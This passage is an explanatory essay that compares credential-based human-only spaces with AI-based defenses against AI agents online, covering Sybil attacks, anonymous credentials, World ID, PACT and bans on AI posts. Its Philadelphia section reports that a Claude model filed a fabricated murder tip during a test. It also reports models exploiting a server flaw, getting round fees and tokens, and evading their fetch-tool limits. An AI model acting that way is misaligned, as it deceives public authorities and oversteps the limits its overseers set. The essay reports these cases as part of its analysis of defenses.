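# Segregation versus counter-AI as defenses against pervasive AI agents

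## AI agents in spaces built for people

Comment sections, job portals, polls and police tip lines are mostly run on the assumption that their users are people. AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as browsing, posting or buying with little human direction, now use them too. Operators can defend these spaces in two broad ways. Segregation keeps AI out with a credential, a rule or a physical barrier. Counter-AI, also called defensive AI, leaves the space open and uses AI to find, filter, resist or repair what hostile AI does there. Requiring students to hand over their phones at the door of an exam hall is an example of segregation. An email account with a spam filter relies on counter-AI, since anyone can write to the address and software sorts what arrives.

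Segregation and counter-AI can be used together, and often are. Segregation depends on identifying who or what is trying to enter a space, while counter-AI depends on catching harmful behavior after entry.

### The Philadelphia tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It used PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where the public can share what they know about open cases. The model was running in an automated test that, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), required it to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One of those pages described a killing and had a tip form.

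During a test, one of Anthropic's Claude models submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police through an online form. The tip began, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) includes more of the text. The model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator. It also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic's instructions for the test prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

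Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude seems to have been producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. If so, nobody was attacking the police, and "hostile" AI is a slightly awkward description of the case. But the form still received a fabricated witness statement, and a defense that only works against malice would do little for the people who read such forms.

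The tip did no visible damage. It carried a spam label and never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, which would have vetted it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Neither that account nor Fortune's reports whether software or a person applied the label. Despite the spam label, the police learned that an AI had written the tip only when Anthropic told them. They then searched the site's records to find it.

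Anthropic came across the submission on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and notified the police nine days later, on October 7. (Bot Mutiny points out that Anthropic's own report dates the notice to October 8.) The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic published its account on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behavior. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a token or a fee to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own tool for fetching pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It shut down the test process behind the tip, added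 a validation step for future tests, and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such actions.

All of those repairs are on the sender's side, so they help the police only with agents whose developers check their logs, find the problem and admit it. A site that cannot count on developers to do this is left with segregation and counter-AI.

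### Three things a defender may want to keep out

A website receives requests from programs at network addresses, and nothing in a request proves that a person is using the program. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), which proposes a part of the web where a person vouches for every visitor, describes how sites have responded. For most of the web's history, they counted each address as one user. Where that was not enough, they set a puzzle that they assumed a person could solve and a program could not, but programs now solve these puzzles too.

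These checks are hard to replace partly because "keeping AI out" can mean several things. A site may want to exclude programs with no person behind them, such as a crawler that copies pages, or the test run that reached the tip form when no one had chosen that page or read the text. It may want to stop one person from running many identities, which people did by hand long before AI agents made it easier. Or it may object to machine-written content even when a person posts it under their own name, as a teacher does when a student hands in a chatbot's essay.

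A defense against any one of these can let the others through. Suppose a city holds an online consultation about a new bus lane and admits commenters by Porcelli's method. Each resident shows a state-issued digital identity document once to an issuer, which gives them a limited number of anonymous tokens. The consultation site blocks any crawler without a token. A resident's browser uses up one token each time the site asks, and the token shows only that a person vouches for the visitor.

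The quota, written *k*, is the greatest number of identities one person can hold on a site in a set period under one issuer. If *k* is 1, each resident appears once, but if *k* is 5, a single opponent of the bus lane can appear as five opponents, each with a valid token. Porcelli treats *k* = 1 as the optimum, but it needs technical components that nobody can yet deploy.

Even at *k* = 1, the city may not get what it hoped for. Porcelli's design deliberately lets a person openly delegate to a program within their quota, so an agent can file the comment. The design also doesn't restrict how the comment is written, and Porcelli explicitly says that a machine may write a page for which a person vouches. If a campaign group circulated a chatbot prompt, three hundred residents could each paste in the text it produced, and the site would correctly record three hundred people.

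The city could instead try a detector, a system that judges from content, behavior or browser signals whether a person or a machine is present. A detector that recognized machine-written text without error, which no real one does, would catch the pasted comments. But it would let through a resident who typed twenty comments by hand under twenty names, and a program that reposted old comments by human authors. It would also flag someone who had used AI only to translate their own opinion into English.

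Which of these failures matters depends on what the space is for. Extra identities can ruin a vote, but it matters little who drafted the accompanying remarks. In an essay competition, who wrote the entries usually matters most, and extra identities matter less. A police tip line needs true information and a witness the detective can call back, and a human hoaxer provides neither, just as Claude didn't. If someone at Anthropic had let the test use their tokens, a token check might not have stopped the Philadelphia tip.

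### The Sybil attack

Computer scientists use the term "Sybil attack" for one party posing as many participants to gain influence or resources. The name comes from the book *Sybil*, a case study of a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. The attack works on any system that gives weight to each participant, such as product ratings, online polls, or a network of computers that settles disputes by majority. The attacker registers many accounts and has them act as if they were unrelated, so that each one counts as a separate participant.

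Microsoft researcher John Douceur set out the basic theory in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). According to Porcelli's summary, he showed that Sybil attacks are always possible without a logically centralized authority, such as a trusted agency that certifies identities. Douceur allowed exceptions only where participants have nearly equal resources and coordinate closely, conditions no one can assume in a large open network.

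Participants in a network know each other only through the messages they exchange. If one wants to be sure that two names belong to different parties and has no authority to consult, it can test the names itself, or it can accept a new name when participants using names it has already accepted vouch for it.

Testing means giving each name a task that uses up something scarce, such as computing time. The task has to be light enough for the weakest honest participant to finish, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can complete ⌊ρ⌋ tasks at once (ρ rounded down to a whole number) and pass as ⌊ρ⌋ separate parties. If the weakest honest participant has an old laptop and the attacker has a thousand times its computing power, the attacker gets a thousand identities. This limit holds only if all the tests run at the same moment. Otherwise, the attacker can use the same machine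 for one test after another and claim an unlimited number of identities.

Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. An attacker who controls enough accepted names to meet the threshold can use them to vouch for any number of invented ones.

The puzzles that websites set are a version of Douceur's resource test in which the scarce resource is human attention. They were never very strong, and by 2010, Porcelli notes, a market was reselling human labor to solve them for as little as one dollar per thousand. Agents that can read, click and write remove most of the remaining scarcity, and so raise Douceur's ρ, because a single operator can run far more plausible accounts than one person could attend to.

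A central authority has its own drawbacks. The 2006 SybilGuard paper, which proposes detecting fake identities from the pattern of who trusts whom, concedes that an authority could easily control Sybil attacks by issuing one credential per person. According to Porcelli, the paper objects that a single body trusted by every user worldwide is hard to establish, and that demands for sensitive information scare users away. Proposed personhood credentials are meant to keep the benefits of an authority without exposing users' identities, by proving that someone is a person without revealing who.

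Defenders who rely on counter-AI mostly do without an authority that certifies identities, so they cannot guarantee that forty accounts belong to forty people. They can still look for accounts that act in concert, or limit what those accounts achieve. Douceur's theorem establishes that an attack using fake accounts is possible, not that it is profitable, and a site that makes forty fake accounts cost more than they earn may see few of them. The theorem also addresses only duplicate identities. An agency that certified every human being exactly once would prevent duplicates, but any of those people could still hand their credential to a machine.

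### How much of the web is automated

Automated traffic made up more than 53% of all web traffic in 2025, according to a count by the security company Thales that Porcelli cites. That includes search engine crawlers, scrapers and other simple scripts, many of them much older than today's AI and most not designed to pass for a person. The figure also measures traffic rather than visitors, and one busy crawler can generate more traffic than many human readers combined.

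Figures from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, give a partial breakdown, again by way of Porcelli. As of December 2025, humans made 47% of requests for HTML pages on its network and bots other than AI crawlers made 44%, which leaves about 9% for AI crawlers. Most of the automated requests on this network therefore came from other bots, and even the AI crawlers were collecting pages rather than taking part in discussions or polls. Publishers have good reason to resent some of these crawlers, which sent back as little as one visitor for hundreds of thousands of pages fetched. The figures may also miss some AI agents, since an agent that works through a person's ordinary browser can look like a human visitor. Neither count gives the number of AI agents taking part in spaces meant for people.

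Dolezal and colleagues (2026) estimated that roughly 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Porcelli, who reports the result, notes that the sites were "classified" as such, so the estimate depends on the classifier's accuracy. The category includes both sites that a program produced entirely and sites whose owners had help with the wording. Because the figure covers only new websites, it is weak evidence about the web as a whole and weaker evidence about what people read, since many new sites have almost no audience. It also doesn't measure whether a person was responsible for a site, as a bakery owner is even when a chatbot writes the bakery's homepage.

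Two studies suggest that people cannot reliably tell language models from humans. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran a three-party Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and decides which one is the person. According to Porcelli's summary, judges identified a model prompted to adopt a humanlike persona as the person 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. In another study that Porcelli cites, 4,600 participants could not detect self-presentations written by a language model.

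These results measure how well people can detect a model that is set up to pass as human. They do not show how often agents on the web try to pass, and the 73% applies to a model with a persona prompt, not to language models in general. Judges in a test also see only the conversation, whereas a forum moderator can check an account's history and later activity, and software can use signals that readers never see.

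None of these numbers measures the problem of one person with many identities. The closest is Meta's estimate, quoted by Porcelli, that about 10% of its monthly active users are duplicate accounts and about 4% are false ones. This is an imperfect measure, because a duplicate account may belong to someone who forgot a password, and Meta's figure for false accounts can include only those it has some way of estimating.

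## The case for human-only spaces secured by credentials

Since AI agents can imitate much of what people do online, supporters of credentials argue that sites should require evidence of something AI cannot copy, such as a living body, an entry in a state register or an in-person meeting. The check happens once, away from the sites, and the person then carries a digital proof that each site only has to verify.

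Later designs build on the version of this argument in *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024). The paper points out that AI-run accounts are becoming cheaper to run and harder to tell from people, since models can write about experiences they never had, generate a face for a video call and browse a site like an ordinary user.

Adler and colleagues say that AI cannot pass as a person offline or forge state-of-the-art cryptography. A personhood credential relies on both limits. The issuer grants it only after a step with an offline component, then signs it digitally so that nobody else can produce one. Co-author Tobin South says in MIT's *3 Questions* that the offline step could be showing up in person or having an existing relationship with the government, such as a tax ID number.

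The offline premise seems sound, at least until a machine can pass for a person at a registry counter. The cryptographic premise needs periodic rechecking because it depends on certain mathematical problems that, as of 2024, neither people nor machines could solve efficiently. Anyone who found an efficient solution to one of these problems could forge the credentials that depend on it, and issuers would have to switch to a different scheme.

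If both premises hold, the defense doesn't weaken as AI gets better at imitation. A detector trained on last year's agents may miss this year's, but a signature check gives the same result whether the visitor is a simple script or the most capable model. However, the check doesn't show who is using the credential, and a person can lend or sell theirs.

Adler and colleagues also compare credentials with the methods sites use now, including puzzles, paid subscriptions, AI content detection, selfie checks and phone numbers. They find that these often fail to resist capable AI, include everyone or protect privacy. They worry that without a better option, a government or platform under enough pressure from fake accounts might demand legal identification everywhere and end up with a record of everything each person does online. They see a credential that proves only personhood as partly a way to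 avoid that.

### One credential per person, without a trail

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a personhood credential system. First, each issuer gives an eligible person at most one credential. Second, the holder can use it under a separate pseudonym at each service, and nobody can link the pseudonyms to one another or to the holder, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

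The requirements are hard to meet together. Suppose Maria uses her credential to join a gardening forum and an addiction support group. The forum has to detect any attempt to register twice, which normally requires a record of who she is. But if the forum and the support group compare their member lists, the comparison must not reveal that she belongs to both. Many official identity systems aren't designed to do this. Estonia's national ID card, for instance, lets citizens sign contracts online but isn't meant to hide which cardholder signed.

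A service that meets both requirements can offer one account per person and keep out someone it has banned without learning anyone's name. But the limit applies to each issuer separately, so someone who qualifies with a government, a university and an iris-scanning company could hold three credentials. Adler and colleagues accept this because having several issuers gives people a choice and avoids concentrating power in one body, while the total number of credentials stays limited. They do not favor a particular design, and their definition does not require biometrics.

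*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) turns such requirements into formal definitions. It describes an "ideal functionality", an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy party that does the job and reveals only what it should. Cryptographers then try to prove that a real protocol, which has no such party, is just as secure. The paper defines properties including resistance to Sybil attacks and unlinkability across contexts, and gives efficient constructions that achieve them.

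The framework adds a second kind of credential, a "verifiable relationship credential", which one person can issue to another to record a real-world interaction or the recipient's reputation. This fills a gap, since a personhood credential doesn't establish that its holder is honest. A contractor might use a personhood credential to prove that she has only one account on a marketplace, and relationship credentials from past customers to show that she finished the work.

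LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action*, which presents a demonstration of the idea, lists companies, universities and communities as possible issuers of the personhood credential. Such an issuer confirms that the holder is unique within its own ecosystem. This is much weaker than confirming that the holder is unique in the world, because a university, for example, cannot know which other credentials its students hold.

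### Blind signatures, zero-knowledge proofs and nullifiers

Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer part 2* (2026) describes three roles in an anonymous credential system. The issuer gives the user a credential, typically after checking their identity in the ordinary way. The user then shows the credential to a site, using three cryptographic tools to stay anonymous.

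A **blind signature**, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed for payments in the early 1980s, lets an issuer sign something without seeing it. The usual analogy is an envelope lined with carbon paper. Maria seals a slip of paper inside, the issuer checks her documents and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip. When she later hands over the slip, anyone can recognize the signature, but the issuer cannot tell whose envelope the slip came from.

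The RSA version does this with remainders. Say the issuer publishes 33 and 3, and keeps 7 secret. It signs a value by raising it to the 7th power and taking the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the 3rd power and taking the remainder again, which should give back the original value.

Maria's browser picks a random value, 5, as her token, and a blinding factor, 2. Using the issuer's public exponent, 3, it calculates 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the issuer 7, the remainder after dividing by the public modulus, 33. The issuer signs that number by raising it to its secret exponent, also 7, and 7⁷ leaves a remainder of 28. Her browser divides by the blinding factor and gets 14, which is the signature the issuer would have put on 5 itself. A site can verify the signature by checking that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5. The issuer saw only 7 and 28 and doesn't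 know the blinding factor, so it cannot connect them to the 5 and 14 that the site sees. In general, for a public modulus *n*, public exponent *e*, secret exponent *d*, token *m* and blinding factor *r*, (*m* · *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ · *r* (mod *n*), so dividing by *r* leaves a valid signature on *m*. Real keys run to hundreds of digits, which keeps outsiders from working out the secret exponent.

A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. signumgc's *Prevent Double Human* retells a well-known illustration by Quisquater and colleagues. A circular cave has one entrance and two paths, which meet at a locked magic door. Maria says she knows the code to the door, and a buyer wants proof before paying for it. She walks in by whichever path she likes while the buyer waits outside. The buyer then calls out the path by which she must return. She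 can always obey if she knows the code, because she can go through the door if necessary, but otherwise she will be on the wrong side about half the time. Her chance of passing 20 rounds without the code is about one in a million, and the buyer still hasn't learned the code by the end.

In a credential proof, the secret is the credential, and the statement is something like "I hold a valid document signed by this issuer". A phone can send the whole proof in a single message. Porcelli cites a scheme by Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat that proves possession of a signed, unexpired and unrevoked identity document on a phone in under a second.

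If nobody can link two such proofs from the same credential, Maria can send a site a hundred of them and look like a hundred people. A **nullifier** prevents this. Her phone combines a secret in the credential with a label for the context, such as "bus-lane consultation", and runs them through a one-way function that always turns the same input into the same code. If she returns to the consultation, the site receives the same code and rejects her. A gardening forum has a different label, so it receives an unrelated code. The zero-knowledge proof also confirms that the phone derived the code from a valid credential, so she cannot make up a code.

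The limit depends on the label. A label that names only the site permanently limits each person to one account there. If the label also includes the month, the limit resets at the start of each month. If it names no site, every site receives the same code and can use it to track the holder across sites.

### World ID: an iris scan

World ID, developed by Sam Altman's co-founded company Tools for Humanity, uses biometrics to verify that each user is a real and unique person. People enroll at an Orb, a device that photographs their eyes. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes World as saying that the Orb takes images of the eyes and face to confirm that a real person is there, and turns them into an iris code. World says the Orb then checks that the person has never enrolled before, encrypts the images, and sends them to the person's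 phone. Dock's *Inside World ID how proof of human works video and takeaways* says irises were chosen because they carry a great deal of detail and because people don't leave traces of them everywhere, as they do with fingerprints.

Two scans of the same eye differ slightly, so the uniqueness check must look for near matches. According to *Privacy deep dive*, an older post for developers, the system compares the code from a new scan with the codes from earlier ones and rejects the enrollment if the distance between any two is below a threshold. By World's own count, which Porcelli takes from whitepapers updated in March 2026, about 18 million people have passed verification, or roughly one in 450 worldwide.

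A near-match test becomes harder to run as enrollment grows, because each newcomer has to differ from everyone already enrolled. Suppose, for illustration, that the codes of two different people were close enough to count as a match once in a billion comparisons. With 18 million codes on file, about 1.8% of newcomers would be mistaken for someone else. Requiring a closer match would wrongly reject fewer newcomers but let more people enroll twice.

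Once a person passes, the system adds their "identity commitment", a scrambled form of a secret on their phone, to a public list. To use World ID on a site, the person scans a QR code or taps a link, and the phone sends the site a zero-knowledge proof that its secret matches an entry on the list, without showing which one. The site's developer supplies an application ID and an action, such as casting a vote, and WorldDAO's *Worldcoin protocol* explains that these set the scope of the nullifier. A person is therefore unique within each context, and two applications receive different nullifiers for the same person.

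Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World ID has three tiers of verification: a selfie, a government-issued ID and the Orb, which scans the iris. Each company that uses World ID chooses which tier to require. Much of the original argument for credentials doesn't apply to the selfie tier, because Adler and colleagues expect AI to generate faces, and they advise institutions to reconsider their confidence in selfie checks. A site may have good commercial reasons to accept selfies, but its users can't assume that everyone there has been verified by an Orb.

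World also has ways to check that the person presenting a credential is the one who enrolled. *BioBind* (2026), a proposal for a competing biometric system, describes two. World's Face Auth compares faces on the user's own phone. A separate design compares the raw biometrics in a sealed part of a cloud server, which then signs the result. That design was still a draft as of October 31, 2026.

### The Clear Human Web: a state identity document

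Enrolling people one by one is slow, and Porcelli considers it the hard part of every design that requires it. The Clear Human Web avoids this step because states already keep registers of their residents. Under EU law, each member state must offer a free digital identity wallet, an app that holds a person's official identification data. Each person's set of data must be unique within that state. According to a European Commission discussion paper, possessing such data would be enough to indicate a human user, provided a rate limit prevents reuse.

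Porcelli puts one registered issuer between the wallet and the sites, for two reasons. If sites queried the wallet directly, those that received the same identification data could match their records and recognize its owner. EU rules also let only registered organizations query a wallet.

Maria's browser requests new tokens from the issuer about once per epoch, the lifetime of the issuer's signing key. The issuer requests the identification data from her wallet, with no name, birth date or other attribute disclosed, along with a pseudonym the wallet generates for this issuer. It checks that the data carry a valid state signature and that the state hasn't revoked them. It then blind-signs *k* tokens and records only the pseudonym and the number of refills.

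Maria's visits to a site don't involve the wallet or the issuer. When she opens a page, the site replies with a standard challenge that lists the issuers it accepts, and her browser answers with a stored token. The site checks the signature against the issuer's published key, confirms that nobody has already spent that token there, and opens a session. For the rest of the session she can read without spending more tokens, up to a rate limit the site sets. Because the issuer signed blind, it cannot recognize her token even if the site hands it over.

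An issuer could try to get around this by signing Maria's tokens with a special key that marks them as hers. Her browser prevents that by accepting only signatures that match the published key. The issuer might also notice that she collected tokens seconds before someone visited a particular site, so the browser normally collects them well in advance.

The design provides separate access for machines that identify themselves. A search engine's crawler can sign its requests, and each site decides whether to let it in. In a separate check for publishers, a person who runs a site gets the issuer to blind-sign its domain name. Readers' browsers can then show that a person vouches for the site, but this doesn't mean that the content is honest.

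This version works better for reading than for voting. The issuer cannot see where anyone spends tokens, so it cannot set a separate quota for each site, and *k* must cover all the sessions a person opens anywhere during the epoch. If an avid reader needs 200 sessions, *k* must be at least 200, and the same reader could appear at the bus-lane consultation 200 times.

Porcelli acknowledges that comments and votes have a different requirement, because a site must be able to recognize and refuse a visitor without knowing their name. The ideal version needs neither tokens nor an issuer. Each person proves in zero knowledge that they possess the identification data, using a single pseudonym for each site and epoch. The pseudonym works as a nullifier and lets people read widely even when *k* = 1.

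### The bound on identities

For the version with tokens, Porcelli proves a limit on how many visitors one person can be. Let *I*ₛ be the set of issuers that site *s* accepts, and *k*ᵢ the number of tokens that issuer *i* gives each pseudonym per epoch. Then the number of distinct visitors that person *p* can be on site *s* during epoch *e* satisfies

*N*(*p*, *s*, *e*) ≤ Σ *k*ᵢ, summed over all issuers *i* in *I*ₛ.

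If the bus-lane consultation accepts two issuers and each has *k* = 5, one resident can appear as at most 10 visitors. Accepting only one of them lowers the maximum to 5, while adding a third with *k* = 50 raises it to 60, so one issuer with a high limit can defeat the purpose of the others' low limits. Even if there are two issuers with *k* = 1, one resident can still appear as two visitors.

The bound also limits automated copying. If a site allows *R* pages per hour and sessions of *T* hours, one person and their programs can fetch at most *N* · *R* · *T* pages per epoch. With 10 identities, 60 pages an hour and two-hour sessions, the maximum is 1,200. Sites can already limit each network address this way, but a scraper can evade that limit by renting more addresses.

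Porcelli's bound holds provided every issuer the site accepts is honest and the person enrolls with each issuer under only one pseudonym.

An issuer that signs tokens without checking documents, or without counting the tokens it signs, lets unlimited identities into every site that accepts them. The remedy is to remove the issuer from the list of trusted issuers, which stops its tokens from working. How quickly this happens depends on who maintains the list, and Porcelli leaves open whether that should be the EU, national governments or each site.

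Today's wallets do not enforce the limit of one pseudonym. The current technical concept requires them to let a user hold several pseudonyms at the same organization and delete them at will. A resident who has used up five tokens can create a new pseudonym, present the same identification data again and collect five more. With three pseudonyms at each of the two issuers, the resident in the example could appear 30 times instead of 10. The only extra step is presenting the data again, which is unlikely to deter someone determined to flood a consultation with responses. A user can also get a new pseudonym by installing a second wallet on the same device.

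The issuer could instead count how often each person presents their identification data, since it sees the data at each refill. But it would have to recognize the same person's data every time, which the design otherwise tries to avoid. This method would also stop working once wallets hold batches of single-use copies of the data, which planners have discussed for privacy reasons.

A better fix would be for the wallet to limit each person to one pseudonym per purpose. The European Commission has discussed this as a defense against troll farms, and the wallet's technical framework keeps it as a requirement, but the current concept doesn't support it. Researchers have published ways to build it, so mostly standards and software are missing. Until those exist, a site using Porcelli's tokens can be fairly confident that a person vouches for each visitor, but not that it is a different person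 each time.

### PACT: a scarce relationship

Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) starts from a more modest goal. PACT stands for Private Access Control Tokens, which Mozilla is designing with Cloudflare and other companies. In their view, bots do harm mainly by operating beyond human scale, as when they post thousands of spam comments or try millions of stolen passwords. A site can stop this by holding each visitor to a rate limit tied to something an attacker can't easily acquire in bulk, without knowing whether the visitor is human.

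Such scarce things include phone numbers, email addresses, paid subscriptions and accounts in good standing. Mozilla gives the example of VPNs, services that hide their users' network addresses. Many sites block VPN users because thousands of customers, some of them bots, may share one address. But the VPN company knows who its subscribers are and could vouch for each of them.

In PACT's terms, the VPN company is an "Anchor". It gives the subscriber's browser a few "Endorsements", which are tokens that nobody can trace back to when they were issued. When the subscriber visits a newspaper, the browser trades an Endorsement for a "Credential" from the newspaper's "Moderator", which manages the newspaper's rate limits and is often the newspaper itself. The Moderator learns that one of the Anchors it trusts has vouched for the visitor, but not which one.

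The Credential contains a balance. On each visit, the Moderator can raise it for good behavior or lower it for suspicious activity, without seeing the total or recognizing the visitor. The Moderator can shut a visitor out by not returning an updated Credential. Visitors without a suitable Endorsement go through the checks sites use today, such as puzzles and logins.

Hiding the Anchor protects visitors but makes the site less precise in setting their initial access. If a Moderator gave more initial access to people with a bank account than to people with a free email address, the difference would reveal which Anchor had vouched for them. Everyone therefore starts with the access suited to the weakest Anchor on the list and earns more through their behavior.

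PACT does not create human-only spaces by itself. An AI agent can carry its user's Credentials, or the company that runs the agent can act as its Anchor. To restrict access to people, a site would have to accept only Anchors that vouch for people, and even then it would admit agents working for those people. When Cloudflare announced the project in June 2026, it described the aim as helping "humans and bots prove that their traffic is not malicious".

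Porcelli objects that a scarce relationship costs an attacker the same as it costs a user. Mozilla makes almost the same observation about paid subscriptions, but considers it an advantage. Which view is right depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Suppose an acceptable phone number costs $2. Ten thousand identities then cost $20,000, which is far too much for someone posting spam links that earn a few cents each, but not for a property developer trying to sway a planning decision worth millions. An iris or an official identity document is harder to buy in bulk, although people can still sell access to their own.

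Porcelli also criticizes the nullifier in MoLE, the draft protocol behind PACT, because it depends on the credential and the epoch but not on the site. Either the same nullifier appears at several sites and links the visits, or the holder can use it at only one site per epoch. The draft dates from July 2026 and may well change. MoLE also lets a person prove in zero knowledge that they hold a state-issued digital document, which would give PACT much the same foundation as the Clear Human Web.

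Vouching for the device would be simpler, and Apple has done it since 2022. Its Private Access Tokens let iPhones and Macs skip many puzzles by showing that the hardware is genuine. Mozilla objects that device checks give manufacturers control over which software people may use to browse the web. Device checks also have a drawback for human-only spaces, because an agent may be operating a genuine phone.

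### What people can use at the end of 2026

World ID is the only one of the three designs that the public can use today. PACT is still a plan. According to Cloudflare, the developers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge have committed to developing it and submitting it for standardization, but Mozilla says that many details remain open and the whole system needs rigorous privacy and security analysis. Parts of it may arrive sooner. In the slides for *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, Schlesinger reports that Cloudflare and Google are exploring the hidden-balance technique for rate-limiting AI agents.

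The Clear Human Web is still only a proposal. Porcelli argues that sites could install their part now, but the scheme also needs EU wallets and a registered issuer. Member states have until December 24, 2026 to offer a wallet, and most will miss the deadline. By mid-September, only three of the 27 had delivered one, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). On October 26, *EUDI Wallet Tracker*, which also covers some non-EU countries, listed three wallets in production, eight in public pilots and 22 in closed pilots.

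Gatis Ozols, a Latvian official, was even more pessimistic, saying in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), published on December 2, that practically no country would be on time and that the European Commission was still working on certification requirements. The accounts may differ because a wallet that residents can download has not necessarily passed certification. Similarly, The Quantum Space's *Europe's Digital Identity Wallets Are Racing Towards the Deadline* (2026) notes that several national identity apps have many users but still need technical and certification work to qualify as EU wallets.

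Germany plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on January 2, 2027, with about 40 partners, according to Liang (2026) in *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet 'd-you'*. IT Finanzmagazin's *D-You* (2026) still gave that date in late November. The launch may still be delayed. In September, Leisegang (2026) reported in *Das sind die Hürden zum Start der digitalen Brieftasche „d‑you“* that the digital ministry had security problems to solve and that the government could postpone the launch if risks remained.

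The closest official counterpart to Porcelli's scheme is the EU's age-verification system. A dedicated provider issues people with batches of attestations that they are over a certain age, and sites don't have to register to accept them. In April 2026 the European Commission urged member states to make the system available by the end of the year. It is a useful precedent for turning a state document into something any site can check. But the provider sees each attestation it issues and could use it to recognize the holder later, which an issuer of blind tokens could not do.

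## The case for human-only spaces secured by community rules

A credential can show that a person vouches for a visitor, but not who wrote the visitor's posts. Most communities that care about authorship have chosen a simpler defense, forbidding AI-written contributions and asking moderators to enforce the ban. A forum can adopt such a rule in an afternoon, without waiting for a government digital ID wallet or an iris scanner.

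The obvious weakness is that moderators often can't tell whether someone has broken the rule, but many useful rules have the same weakness. A book club expects its members to read the book but doesn't test them on it. Some skip the reading, but most do it because they want the others to think well of them, and nobody has to argue each month about whether it's expected.

A ban on AI text can work the same way. Newcomers who believe that pasting in a chatbot's answer is helpful learn that it isn't allowed. Moderators have a published reason for removing a post, and some communities word their rules so that moderators don't have to prove how the post was written. Members who value their standing also have a reason not to post AI text.

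This deters some members more than others. Suppose that posting AI text is worth *g* to a member, that moderators catch it with probability *p*, and that a member who is caught loses standing worth *L*. A purely self-interested member complies if *p* · *L* > *g*. If moderators catch one violation in 20, the standing at risk must be worth more than 20 times the gain. A volunteer with a ten-year record may have that much to lose, but someone with a new account has almost nothing to lose and can register another.

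### What the rules protect

The most common concern is volunteers' time. Writing a long post used to take more effort than reading it, which limited how much material anyone could impose on a community. With a chatbot, writing the post takes less effort than reading it. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* reports that when Wikipedia's editors made it easier to delete AI-written articles in August 2025, one of them argued that quickly generated bogus content is a problem unless editors can delete it just as quickly. Wikipedia's essay on large language models likewise asks editors to make sure AI-assisted edits don't add to other volunteers' maintenance work.

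Members also need to trust one another. When a stranger describes coping with a divorce, readers reply assuming the divorce happened. And some communities value human authorship for its own sake, however good machine-written text might be. "It's important to Wikipedians that our content be written by humans," an editor known as Barkeep49 says in Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026).

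These concerns can pull apart. An accurate, concise AI-written answer costs reviewers little but still disappoints someone who came for human company.

### Stack Exchange: fewer AI answers and slower help

Stack Exchange, a network of nearly 180 question-and-answer communities, is one of the few places where the effects of banning AI-generated answers have been measured. Its programming site, Stack Overflow, banned ChatGPT answers on December 5, 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. By April 2023, 18 of the network's communities had bans. Moderators enforced them using detection software and their own judgment, and could suspend people who broke the rule.

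Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, compared 15 communities that banned generative AI with 85 similar ones that didn't. They ran a detector on about 230,000 answers and classified 3.6% as AI-generated, counting only answers for which the detector gave a likelihood above 90%. The two groups had similar shares of AI-generated answers before the bans. Afterward, the share fell sharply in the communities with bans and rose slightly in the others.

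The rule worked, though some AI answers kept appearing. The size of its effect is less certain, because a detector can't tell a member who gave up ChatGPT from one who learned to reword its output.

The bans also increased the number of questions by 13% on average, while the number of answers per question stayed about the same. But the share of questions that received an accepted answer (one the asker marked as solving the problem) within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points. Only about 16% of questions in the data got an accepted answer that quickly, so the share fell by roughly a fifth.

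Both effects appeared only in communities outside science and technology, such as those about the arts, culture and everyday life. Ma and colleagues found that questions increased where AI was less reliable and people expected more social interaction, and that quick answers declined where AI was reliable and interaction mattered little. After the bans, people also wrote longer and more sociable questions and answers, which may partly explain why solutions took longer.

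Programmers may care less whether a human wrote an answer, because they can run a suggested fix and see whether it works. Wang and Zheng (2024), whose study Ma and colleagues discuss, found that both questions and answers declined after the ban in a set of communities dominated by Stack Overflow.

Enforcing the rule led to a dispute between moderators and the company that owns the network. In May 2023, the company told moderators to stop suspending most users suspected of using AI, because it believed they were punishing innocent people. Many moderators went on strike in June, arguing that this made the rule unenforceable. The two sides reached an agreement in August.

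### Wikipedia: removal without proof

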